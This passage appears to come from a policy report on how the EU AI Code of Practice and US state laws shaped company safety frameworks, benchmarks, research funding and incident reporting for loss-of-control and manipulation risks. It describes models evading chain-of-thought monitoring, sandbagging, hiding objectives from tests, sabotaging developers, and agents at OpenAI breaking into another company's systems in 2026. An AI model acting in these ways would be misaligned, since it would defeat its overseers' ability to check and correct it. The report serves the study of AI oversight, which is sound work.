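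The category returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists the EU Code's four risks. The document serves as OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the Code. It sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It sets none for harmful manipulation and notes only that OpenAI's approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

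OpenAI took essentially that position when it dropped the category. The EU list seems to have led OpenAI to restore the heading, but not a threshold for pre-release tests. This looks like a gap, since the Code requires tiers for all four risks, but the full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more than the public summary.

Google added a manipulation level on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the final Code. In its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025), Google credited collaboration with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that Google also presented the level as building on its own research. The timing and the shared label still suggest that the Code played some part. These explanations can both be true, since a company can study a subject for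 years and then move that work into its main framework when a regulator asks about it.

Google's entry came with more testing than OpenAI's. A Google representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) published one such study in March. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to material without AI, a model they had explicitly steered, or a model without explicit steering. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and tested whether people's behaviour had changed. The study examined how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) and whether the manipulation works (efficacy).

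Anthropic's documents follow the American pattern. Its December 2025 announcement of a framework for California covered cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, but did not mention manipulation. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for frontier developers built around four risks, which were biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and AI that automates its own research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Manipulation was again missing. Anthropic signed the EU Code, so it has to assess manipulation for the AI Office whether or not it thinks American law should require this.

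The tracer therefore supports a fairly strong claim that what a company lists in a document depends on which law the document is meant to satisfy. It supports only a weak claim about research, because OpenAI and Google were subject to the same EU entry, yet Google published an experiment and OpenAI published a paragraph explaining why it preferred monitoring.

### OpenAI's tracked and researched risks

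The 2025 Preparedness Framework divided risks into two groups. Tracked Categories had thresholds, evaluations and safeguards. Research Categories were risks that OpenAI considered potentially serious and wanted to study further, but that did not yet meet its five criteria for tracking. One criterion was that OpenAI could measure the capability.

Four of the five Research Categories concerned loss of control: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, and undermining safeguards. The fifth was nuclear and radiological risk. Most of the closest equivalents to the EU's category therefore had no thresholds. The framework also addressed misalignment elsewhere. In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic praised it for prominently including the risk from misaligned models in internal use, but judged the proposed safeguards inadequate and the commitments weak.

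The Code doesn't allow a signatory to leave loss of control in a research group, because every specified risk needs measurable tiers. In the 2026 document, OpenAI accordingly has three. Paraphrased, they are:

- Tier 1: the model reliably completes complicated tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives people only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily.
- Tier 2: the model does sustained work at roughly the level of a human expert and is able to evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning text it generates before answering).
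- Tier 3: the model outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out its evading human control.

This is the best example of a list changing a framework's content. OpenAI had treated most of these abilities as subjects for research, and a year later it had written thresholds for them. But it calls the tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement, which it was already tracking. OpenAI had to write something in the required format even though the underlying measurement problem remained.

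The tiers also fit the Code's emphasis on capability. A Tier 1 model may underperform subtly "when instructed", and a Tier 2 model can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized". An evaluator can't tell from either phrase how to classify a model that does these things without instruction. The scale also combines skill and stealth, so a model that was mediocre at programming but excellent at hiding its actions would match Tier 1 on skill and Tier 2 or 3 on stealth. OpenAI doesn't explain which should decide the tier.

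The cyber tiers are more concrete. The highest one describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A tester can at least check whether an exploit works. OpenAI also ties no specific safeguard to any loss-of-control tier in this document. Its general list includes threat intelligence, classifiers, human review and investigations, which mostly help catch customers who misuse a model.

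OpenAI's definition clearly draws on legal texts. It combines the EU's phrase about an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model with the state laws' phrase about evading a developer or user, and adds murder, assault, extortion and theft, which the state laws list under autonomous conduct. The longer description of possible causes mentions self-improvement twice but omits several causes that the EU names, including self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. The repetition and omissions may be drafting slips, but resistance to goal modification and power-seeking are among the causes that most need tests of what a model tends to do.

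On its website, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the newer document as applying relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. If that is accurate, the loss-of-control tiers mainly restate existing policy for regulators. They could still matter, because the AI Office can ask for evidence that a given model is below Tier 2, which would have been harder when loss of control had no tiers.

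### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The announcement listed "AI sabotage and loss of control" alongside cyber offence and CBRN, and described a tiered system for testing models against each. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time had no category named "AI sabotage and loss of control".

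Anthropic presented most of the new document as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. By this account, the California list put a new label on existing work. The older policy would remain the company's voluntary statement of best practice, and the new document would cover legal requirements. Anthropic also argued that the law was valuable because developers could no longer quietly abandon their commitments when competition increased.

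That benefit depends on which document contains the commitments, because California can enforce only the compliance framework. If Anthropic makes its more ambitious promises about misalignment only in the voluntary policy, it can withdraw them more easily. The GovAI review called separate documents unnecessary at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and tentatively welcomed Google's decision to keep a single framework.

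Having two documents has some merit, because a voluntary policy lets a developer try a demanding standard without risking a penalty for falling short. That freedom could be very valuable for addressing loss of control, but it benefits the public less if outsiders can't tell when the developer has missed its own standard.

Anthropic's clearest new work on loss of control was voluntary. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had determined that the model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence, and its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

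Anthropic's stated reason for the extra reports was that its models had become harder to clear. Legal pressure may have helped, since the EU duties were already in force and SB 53 had become law. But unlike a risk list, the growing difficulty of the assessment can explain why the promise came with one particular model. The GovAI review noted that by spring 2026 Anthropic had also committed to Risk Reports on the overall level of risk from its models, with outside review under certain conditions.

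### xAI's honesty benchmark

xAI divided its framework into malicious use and loss of control from the first draft, in February 2025, so the final Code can't have put the category there. Its version of August 2025 measured loss of control mainly with a benchmark called MASK. The test first finds out what a model gives as the true answer when nothing is at stake. It then puts the model in a situation with pressure to state something else, such as a role in which the truth would embarrass an employer. If the two answers conflict, the model has lied.

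xAI set its limit for deployment at a dishonesty rate below one in two. A model could therefore lie in 49% of the pressured cases and pass.

Honesty matters for control because people who supervise an AI agent often rely on its own reports of what it has done, and a model that lies under mild pressure is harder to supervise. But MASK doesn't give a model any opportunity to copy itself, disable a monitor or resist shutdown. In many of its scenarios the pressure to lie comes from the instructions, so a model that lies may be doing what the user or operator wants, and might count as easy to direct under the EU definition.

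xAI's threshold complicates the objection to capability tiers. It measures behaviour, which the Code makes optional, and is the only entry for loss of control in the table above with a plain numerical limit, but it is also one of the least informative. A behavioural threshold helps only if the behaviour is closely connected to the danger and the limit is strict.

Even a failing score would not necessarily delay an xAI release. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared company frameworks with the Code's requirements. It found that xAI had not explicitly defined how it makes deployment decisions and had left itself room to argue that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. xAI listed possible safeguards, including limiting some functions to trusted parties and temporarily shutting systems down,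 but had not committed to using them at a particular score.

### METR's example framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) repeats the EU definition of loss of control word for word, but it doesn't belong to any AI company. METR wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and released it into the public domain so that anyone could copy it. A researcher counting frameworks that contain the phrase "loss of control" could easily mistake it for a real company's policy.

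The Code doesn't prescribe any tiers, so METR had to invent them, and it proposes two for loss of control. A model reaches the first if it succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. The second covers a model that could sabotage a developer's critical work. Such a model might copy itself out of the developer's systems, undermine safety research, train misaligned successors, disable monitoring, or run inside the company without permission.

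The sabotage tier has no numerical threshold, unlike METR's cyber tier, which a model reaches when it solves, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. Even specialists who set out to write a full set of measurable tiers managed it for cyber offence and AI research but not for sabotage. They left the tier for harmful manipulation as a placeholder.

METR's text goes furthest on safeguards. Before using a sabotage-capable model internally, the imaginary developer would automatically monitor the model's chain of thought, give agents only the permissions they need, require human oversight for high-stakes decisions, and scan its code and training data for sabotage. A separate team would attack the developer's argument that these measures were adequate. OpenAI's public document has nothing as specific for loss of control. Carrying out these measures would be harder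 than copying the text, which a company could do in an afternoon.

In the November 2025 revision, METR added a key showing which passages derive from the EU Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. It also strengthened the disclaimer, stating that it does not believe the example is state of the art or would reduce risks to an acceptable level. Companies may still find the example convenient as a model answer, and its tiers could then come to define compliance in the way Edelman described.

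### Independent comparisons and grades

Three organisations have compared the frameworks systematically, and each measured something different. METR's *Common Elements* describes what the policies share, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment, without scoring them. It is useful for checking whether a company has a particular kind of commitment. METR helped to create this kind of policy, and OpenAI cites METR's original proposal as an influence, so METR is partly comparing companies against its own idea.

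SaferAI, a French non-profit, did give scores in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which suggests that much of the weakness came from companies not copying each other's better ideas. The rest came from practices that almost no company followed, such as setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

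For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies on a wider range of evidence than their frameworks alone. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, received a D or slightly lower. No company scored higher than a D for existential safety, the part of the index closest to loss of control.

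The Future of Life Institute's comparison for the index helps explain the differences. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to proceed, and the decision then went to the board. At Meta, it was unclear who sat on the leadership team that made the decision. The institute also found no mention of an audit function in Meta's or xAI's framework. A well-written tier for loss of control would do little at a company where nobody outside the product team can enforce it.

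None of these exercises can show what the lists achieved, because they all cover documents from before OpenAI's compliance framework and Google's version 3.1. Most of the criteria also concern the general quality of risk management, so a company could improve its score by defining who approves a release, without running another test for loss of control. The exercises are more useful as a baseline. A later edition with the same criteria could show whether frameworks improved after the laws took effect, and whether companies outside the EU Code improved less.

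### System cards and the length of the text

System cards are closer to actual testing because they report a developer's results for a particular model. They also show that test results lead to decisions differently for the two kinds of risk. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported evaluations in each of its three Tracked Categories. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the reasoning version had reached the High threshold in biology, and the company then had to show that its safeguards were sufficient before release. The threat in that category was a person seeking help with a weapon.

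The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 addressed whether the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and Anthropic's answer depended on judgment as well as scores. Anthropic put its fuller argument about misbehaviour in a separate sabotage risk report. Anyone who measured attention by counting pages in the system card would miss that report and underestimate Anthropic's work on loss of control.

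Page counts are at least as likely to err the other way, understating CBRN testing and overstating work on loss of control. CBRN testing may take up few pages because the results are dangerous to publish or because a company reruns established tests and reports the scores in a table. A section on loss of control may be long because its writers have to explain unfamiliar concepts, describe odd behaviour in transcripts and admit that the evidence is inconclusive. A company could therefore write ten pages on alignment from a week of automated conversations and only one on biology from months of laboratory work with human participants.

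Longer frameworks are even weaker evidence of a shift in attention. OpenAI's definition grew because it had to satisfy two laws. A lawyer could write that definition, or copy METR's, without speaking to a researcher. Companies can also spread existing work across more headings. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring might move from AI self-improvement one year to loss of control the next, with the same code and staff.

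The text still provides some information. A company that has published a tier will find it awkward to admit that it never tests for it, and the state laws prohibit false statements about catastrophic risk. New text can also reveal a gap, as OpenAI's empty section on manipulation did. But showing that attention moved would require finding experiments that a developer wasn't already running, or specialists it didn't already employ. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment testing and close monitoring among its safeguards for internal deployment. The heading alone doesn't show whether either is new, how many people work on them, or which other tests the company had to give up.

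## What evaluators and researchers test

Published research is a better source on new experiments than company documents, because a paper has to describe its experiments. This research suggests that the EU list has influenced public spending and how some researchers sort existing tests. There is much less evidence that any list has led to new tests for loss of control, and one reason may be that nobody yet knows how to build good ones.

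### What common benchmarks covered in 2025

A month after the final Code came out, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked in *Bench-2-CoP* how much of it the usual benchmarks covered. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. From the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, they listed the commonly reported benchmarks and picked five whose questions might be relevant to the Code. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer set of expert-written questions would fit the Code better. Together the six contain 194,955 questions.

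There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers labelled a sample of 597, recording which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each question tested. They then compared their labels with those of three language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched theirs most closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers used it to label the whole set, and a single question could count toward several categories.

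The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which of its four risks, so Prandi and colleagues mapped them themselves. The last column below counts only questions about the dangerous capabilities themselves. For loss of control, these are evading oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research.

| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions | Largest component | Questions on the capability itself |
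|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination (104,640) | 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Using capabilities harmfully (1,857) | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) | 0 |

Most of the 813 misalignment questions came from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and tested whether a model knew ethical theories. A model could explain those theories correctly and still delete a database it was told to leave alone. The remaining 31 questions covered power-seeking, models' reasoning about themselves, and autonomy.

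These benchmarks hardly covered loss of control, but they hardly covered weapons or hacking either, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that testers neglect loss of control in favour of misuse. The CBRN total is four times the loss-of-control total mainly because Gemini classed 1,857 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Nearly all of these come from Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of difficult academic questions. A more detailed table lists 1,852 of the exam's questions under harmful use and the same number under hallucination, so Gemini probably attached the same group of labels to most of the exam. The manipulation total is inflated too, because any factual question that a model can get wrong counted as a test of hallucination, which the mapping then counted as a component of manipulation.

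The zeros for loss of control are probably right for these six benchmarks, since exam questions don't give a model the chance to copy itself. But the 597 expert labels are too few to confirm them. If a category has 17 questions in the whole set, a sample of that size would contain about 0.05 of them on average, so the experts most likely had no examples from the rarest categories to check Gemini's work against.

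The choice of benchmarks matters more than any labelling error. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks because they saw little direct relevance to safety, although writing software is a large part of AI research. They also included no tests in which an agent uses tools over many steps, where evidence about loss of control would be expected to appear. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo. Counting questions is also a poor way to measure effort, because an experiment that takes a team several months might add only a few.

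Their defence is that they wanted to compare the Code's demands with the evidence companies publicly offer. The finding holds up well for that purpose. A developer that reported only the usual benchmark scores would have told the AI Office almost nothing about loss of control. The count can't show any effect of the Code, because all six benchmarks are older than its final text. The count is mainly useful as a baseline for a later one, which would need to include agent tests to be informative.

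### A dashboard with four headings

A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, presented a website that grades AI companies on each of the Code's four risks. They ran 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models. They tested each item in its original form, then in several rewordings, and then inside a simulated workplace with documents, a conversation history and some pressure to finish the task. The original form doesn't count toward the grade, because a model may have seen that wording in training.

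Users can choose between a model's average score and a worst-case score, which takes the lowest result for each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Some of that gap is expected, because the lowest of several varying results is always below their average. Still, its size suggests that a model that behaves well on one wording of a test may behave badly on another.

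Of the benchmarks that count toward the grades, eleven concern manipulation, three cyber offence, two CBRN and only one loss of control. The loss of control benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about the model's own wishes, such as whether it would like more power or would side with other AIs against its human operators. This measures how a model describes itself, so a developer could train a model to pick the modest answer without changing what it does when it has access to a real server.

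Emmerson and colleagues also let users count capability against a model. If *s* is the safety score, *c* a general capability score (both out of 100) and *w* the weight on capability, the displayed score is

s^(1−w) · (100 − c)^w

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 when *w* is 0 and about 57 when *w* is 0.5. Taking capability into account is sensible, because a model with bad tendencies is less worrying if it can do little. But the capability score, *c*, comes from a general index of model performance, so a model that improved at mathematics would appear closer to escaping its developer's control.

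The site shows the grades for loss of control and manipulation in the same format, even though the loss-of-control grade rests on one benchmark and the manipulation grade on eleven. Users can open each heading to see this, but they may not take it into account. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had tried the site, and 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

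The Code shaped this project by supplying its headings. Without it, a team collecting safety benchmarks might not have given loss of control a heading at all. The heading led the team to look for an existing test, and they found one they considered clear enough to use. They concede that coverage is uneven, and other researchers might have selected more tests. The Code changed how they presented the evidence on loss of control, but the project added no benchmark designed for that risk.

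### Studies of loss of control itself

Some research on loss of control doesn't test a model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used three methods from safety engineering, a field that has long studied accidents in which no single part fails. They applied the methods to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent, and based the company on published safety frameworks, system cards and laws. They defined loss of control as the point where staff can no longer constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

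Each method turned up a different kind of problem:

- The first method checks whether a published plan of control is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found four tasks with no named person or team to carry them out, including ordering a pause and reporting incidents. The published plans named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could restrict it.
- The second method looks for ways in which a correct command can still fail. A safety team might rightly decide to shut an agent down, but too late, because the alert sat in a queue or the approval took too long.
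- The third method looks at how ordinary work wears safeguards down. Exceptions to the rules pile up, reviewers face more and more AI-written code, and a new model replaces the one for which engineers calibrated the monitoring.

These are hypotheses about how control could fail. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a company's operational data, and they point out that other analysts could have produced a different list from the same documents. A company may also have the missing people without naming them publicly. The third method assumes nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, so it can't cover a model that tries to evade them.

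The study is still a useful correction to the usual focus on capability and propensity. A developer could measure both perfectly and lose track of what its agents are doing if its reviewers were overloaded. Under the EU Code's capability tiers, that developer could report that its model remained in a low tier.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, examined whether quick tests could predict failures in longer, more realistic simulations. They divided the risk into three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on these factors, then multiplied the three scores together.

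Multiplying the three factors reflects the idea that a disaster needs all of them. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. A very capable model that is easy to catch might score 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, while a model with 0.5 on each factor would score 0.125. Multiplication also makes the score sensitive to an error in any one factor. If a model conceals its motives during the tests and the first factor comes out near zero, the whole score does too.

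For the simulations, Huang and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios with 20 variations each (400 cases). They counted a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and got past an automated monitor. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. When they compared individual scenarios as well as models, it was 0.57.

The 0.84 correlation is high but imprecise. With only 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and that calculation assumes the models are independent, although five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario around one aspect of each factor in the score, so the prediction and the outcome overlap by design. In one of their published examples, the instructions directly told the agent to take the hidden action. Failures like this partly reflect obedience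 and reveal less about what a model would do unprompted.

The comparison of individual models is more relevant to the law. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. They resemble the hypothetical pair of models that a capability tier would group together though only one tended to misbehave. In the Qwen models, turning on extended reasoning raised both capability and the scores for misaligned motives, so the two can also rise together.

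The capability factor is made up of tests for autonomy, cyber offence and CBRN. Researchers can therefore study loss of control using tests that developers and governments built to assess misuse risks. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that attention to misuse crowds out attention to loss of control.

### The reasons researchers give

The most direct way to find out whether a law steered research is to ask researchers why they chose their topics, ideally before they learn what the interviewer hopes to find. Their papers are weaker evidence, because authors write the introduction after choosing the topic, and mentioning a new law makes almost any safety paper look more relevant. The stated reasons can still help if one also considers how much of the paper would still make sense without the law.

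| Study | Reason given for the work | Role of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Prandi and colleagues | Common benchmarks may not match what the Code requires | The Code is the subject |
| Emmerson and colleagues | The public can't easily inspect the evidence behind safety claims | The Code supplies the four headings |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Tests of models miss hazards in the surrounding organisation | SB 53 and the Code are context and partly source material |
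| Huang and colleagues | Earlier studies measured isolated warning signs | The AI Act, SB 53 and a Chinese framework appear as signs of concern |

Prandi and colleagues could not have written their paper without the Code, and Emmerson and colleagues would have needed other headings. The other two papers could lose their references to Western law with little change to the method. They report new work on loss of control and give scientific reasons for it, whereas the first two sort existing tests. Four papers, not chosen at random, are far too few to establish a pattern, but they give no support to the idea that researchers began to study loss of control because a legislature named it.

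Regulation may mainly influence how researchers study loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues relied heavily on published safety frameworks, which SB 53 now requires from large developers. Two of the tasks for which they found no named owner, assessing catastrophic risk and preparing quarterly summaries, correspond to duties under that law. A disclosure rule can thus give outside researchers a document to criticise. Huang and colleagues chose their capability tests from domains that "major governance frameworks" had identified, although that term can cover company policies as well as laws.

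The laws have done less to provide a common definition. Carlucci and colleagues argue that neither SB 53 nor the Code defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. They wrote a definition for use inside a company, Huang and colleagues used one that requires lasting escape and irreversible consequences, and Emmerson and colleagues used the Code's. A regulator can't combine their results directly, because a model could do badly under one definition without coming close to meeting another.

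### Public money by risk category

Public spending follows the EU list more closely than the research papers do. In May 2025, the Commission opened a tender for help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put its value at €9,080,000, split into six lots. Four of the lots match the Code's four compulsory risks.

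The tender opened after the third draft had cut the compulsory list to these four risks and before the final Code came out. The AI Office was therefore looking for specialists in loss of control before any company had a duty under the Code to assess it. The list may not have caused the spending, because the office ran both the drafting and the tender, and the list and the spending could both reflect what its officials already considered important. But the AI Act clearly mattered, because it gave the office the power to evaluate models and so a reason to buy tests.

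The match isn't perfect, because a fifth lot covers sociotechnical risks (harms that depend on how people and institutions use AI) and a sixth covers the evaluation of AI agents. The fifth shows that a risk can get public money without being on the compulsory list. The sixth could help work on loss of control, since many of the relevant tests require an agent that acts over many steps. Each lot would get about €1.5 million if the money were split equally, but it need not be.

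Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors on the five lots for specific risks must hold workshops to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and create new evaluation tools "private to the Commission". Keeping a test private makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but a later count of public benchmarks could miss the loss-of-control tests funded most directly under the law.

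Several organisations have announced their part of the work. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* reports that the research non-profit FAR.AI heads the group for the first lot and, under the same tender, will help test for manipulation as a subcontractor on the fourth. SecureBio (2026) named itself, SaferAI and GovAI among the other members of the CBRN group. The consultancy Technopolis Group will work on sociotechnical risks, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*. Public announcements are less clear about who won the loss-of-control lot.

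FAR.AI's two roles show how few organisations do this work. If the same specialists win contracts for several risks, more money for one risk can take their time away from another until they hire more staff. SecureBio's announcement also mentions an earlier contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Biology therefore has specialist suppliers that have sold tests to more than one government.

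The market for outside evaluators under the Code was still developing a year after the Code came out. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026), the AI Office asked experts what qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. Until the Office settles this, developers can more easily argue that they looked for a qualified loss-of-control evaluator and couldn't find one, which the Code accepts as a reason for not using one.

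Britain has no statute that lists the risks of advanced AI models, but its AI Security Institute, known until early 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, pays for work on those risks. DSIT, the government department responsible for the institute, put out a contract worth £950,000 for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. In July 2025 the government also announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended and keeping them under human control. That is more than the whole EU tender, although grants for basic research and contracts for enforcement tests pay for different things. The dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues organised around the EU's list runs on Inspect, the institute's free testing software.

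A government can therefore direct substantial money to work on loss of control without naming it in law, though a statute might add permanence. A British minister can change the institute's priorities without asking Parliament, but the AI Office will have to judge companies' loss-of-control assessments for as long as the Code makes them compulsory, whoever runs the office.

### Whether behavioural tests can support the claims

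More money and better incentives would achieve little if the tests could not answer the question. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this is the situation for some of the most important claims about AI models. Their argument has three steps:

1. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to resist control.
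2. Behavioural tests record only what a model does during the test.
3. A model that suppresses a hidden objective whenever it is under test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

Evaluators then can't distinguish the two models by clean results alone, however many they collect. A safety claim can be true and still be what Seth and Sankarapu call "fragile", meaning that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion or that an independent party can't reproduce the check.

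A small calculation shows how much depends on the third step. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in 1% of tests. If the tests are independent, 300 clean results reduce the 10% to about 0.5%. If the model never slips up, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes. The argument is therefore decisive if concealment is perfect, but much weaker if the model makes occasional mistakes. Nobody knows the slip rate for future models. Repeated tests of a similar kind may also all miss the same thing, so the true reduction would usually be smaller than the formula gives.

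Seth and Sankarapu sensibly accept that behavioural tests can establish that a capability is present, since a model that completes a task must be able to do it. They also accept such tests for bias and for specified kinds of robustness. They object only to claims of absence, which matter more for loss of control than for most misuse risks.

To see how widespread the problem is, the researchers compared 21 laws and other frameworks with the access that independent evaluators normally have. They judged that evaluators could partly check the AI Act's duties if companies gave them more access, but that checking the claims for SB 53 would require access that evaluators don't currently have on a large scale. These ratings involve a good deal of interpretation, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 entries, including these two, against the primary legal text. They also say that SB 53 dropped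 its predecessor's civil penalties, although SB 53 has civil penalties of its own.

As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose using evidence from inside the model. One technique, a linear probe, is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In an experiment they cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They want evaluators to combine probes with two other kinds of internal evidence in voluntary trials. They concede that the methods are immature and that independent checks of this kind are practical today only for models much smaller than the largest ones. A developer could also train a model to look good to a probe, which would make the probe's evidence unreliable too.

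One reply is that the laws don't require developers to prove that a model has no hidden objective. The Code requires an estimate of the risk, and SB 53 mostly requires a description of the developer's approach, so a developer can comply with both while admitting that its tests can't rule out such an objective. Seth and Sankarapu anticipate this reply by separating what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify. But on that reading, the danger is that companies and regulators overstate what the tests prove, and the remedy is partly more honest wording.

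Research on AI control offers a better approach. Testers assume that the model may be hostile and check whether monitoring, permissions and shutdown procedures would hold even if it tried to get around them. Behavioural tests can help show whether these safeguards work, without testers having to establish whether the model has hidden goals. This approach also fits the Code's definition of loss of control, which depends on what people are still able to do.

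Seth and Sankarapu reply that control and internal evidence address different questions, and that regulators often want to know about the model itself. That is fair, but a regulator deciding whether a company may keep running a model might reasonably settle for good evidence that the safeguards would hold. The weakness of the control approach is that this evidence goes out of date. Testers have to attack the safeguards at least as well as the model could, and next year's model may be better at it than they are. The safeguards may also weaken in the ways Carlucci and colleagues describe.

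Outside evaluators also need to see those safeguards, which they can't do if a company only lets them query a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies, with roughly the same access as employees who do similar work. In the first trial, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. A benchmark could not have found them because they were in the monitoring, not the model.

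Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments of agent monitoring, agent permissions and model alignment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They acknowledge that hosting evaluators takes staff time and may displace other work. A model that hides its objectives perfectly would still be a problem for evaluators inside a company, but they could examine far more of its ordinary behaviour than outside testers see.

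They chose this subject mainly because of recent incidents and the commitments that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made afterwards. They note that the EU Code requires independent outside evaluators and Illinois requires a yearly audit, but that most third-party evaluations so far have given evaluators no access to a developer's live internal systems.

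## What the incidents of 2026 show about the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. The EU Code's reporting rules are much broader and probably covered the break-in, if EU law applies to models that are still in testing. The year's incidents also make the effect of the risk lists harder to measure, because companies changed a lot in the following weeks and mostly cited the incidents as their reason.

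### What California and New York count

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same words, as does the Illinois law SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
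- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

Only deception can count as a reportable incident before anyone has suffered harm, and only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

An incident therefore counts as loss of control only once somebody is hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that a government learns little from rules like this that it wouldn't already know. That is slightly too strong, because a single injury is enough and the public might not realise that a model had caused it. But an early report would be most useful when a model has escaped but injured nobody, and the loss-of-control clause doesn't cover that case.

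An earlier draft of the California bill would have covered much more. The table compares AGORA's copy of the enacted law with the draft described in *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | Draft of July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
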